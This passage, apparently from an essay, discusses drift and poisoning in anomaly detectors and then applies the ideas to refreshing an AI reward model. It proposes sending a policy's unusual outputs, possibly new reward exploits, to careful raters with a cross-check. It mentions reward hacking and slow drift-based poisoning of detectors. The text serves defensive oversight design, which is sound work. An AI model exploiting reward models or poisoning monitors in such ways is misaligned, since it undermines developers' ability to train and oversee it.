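Operators also can't tell from unusual data whether an attacker is poisoning the detector or the world has changed. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* studies attackers who send carefully made harmless samples that cause drift, until the detector mistakes a real attack for normal behaviour. Always adapting to drift helps these attackers, but a detector that never adapts becomes outdated.

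The choice is easier when someone can check the labels. Chen and colleagues improved their Android detector by asking analysts to label the apps it was least certain about, which a strict filter might discard. Bursztein also recommends anomaly detection as a first line of defence against new attacks. When the price of bitcoin soared in 2017, criminals began mining it on Google's cloud computers without paying. Google hadn't expected this, but its anomaly detector flagged the unusual use of resources, and Google was able to curb the abuse.

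In a reward refresh, a developer could likewise send unusual outputs to raters with more time and better information, instead of dropping them. If the raters judge them correctly, a new exploit becomes useful training data before it spreads. But the policy's strangest outputs would then have more influence over the next reward model, so mistakes in rating them would do more harm than mistakes in rating ordinary outputs. The developer could have a second group independently rate a sample of these outputs, and hold back the refresh if the two groups often disagreed.
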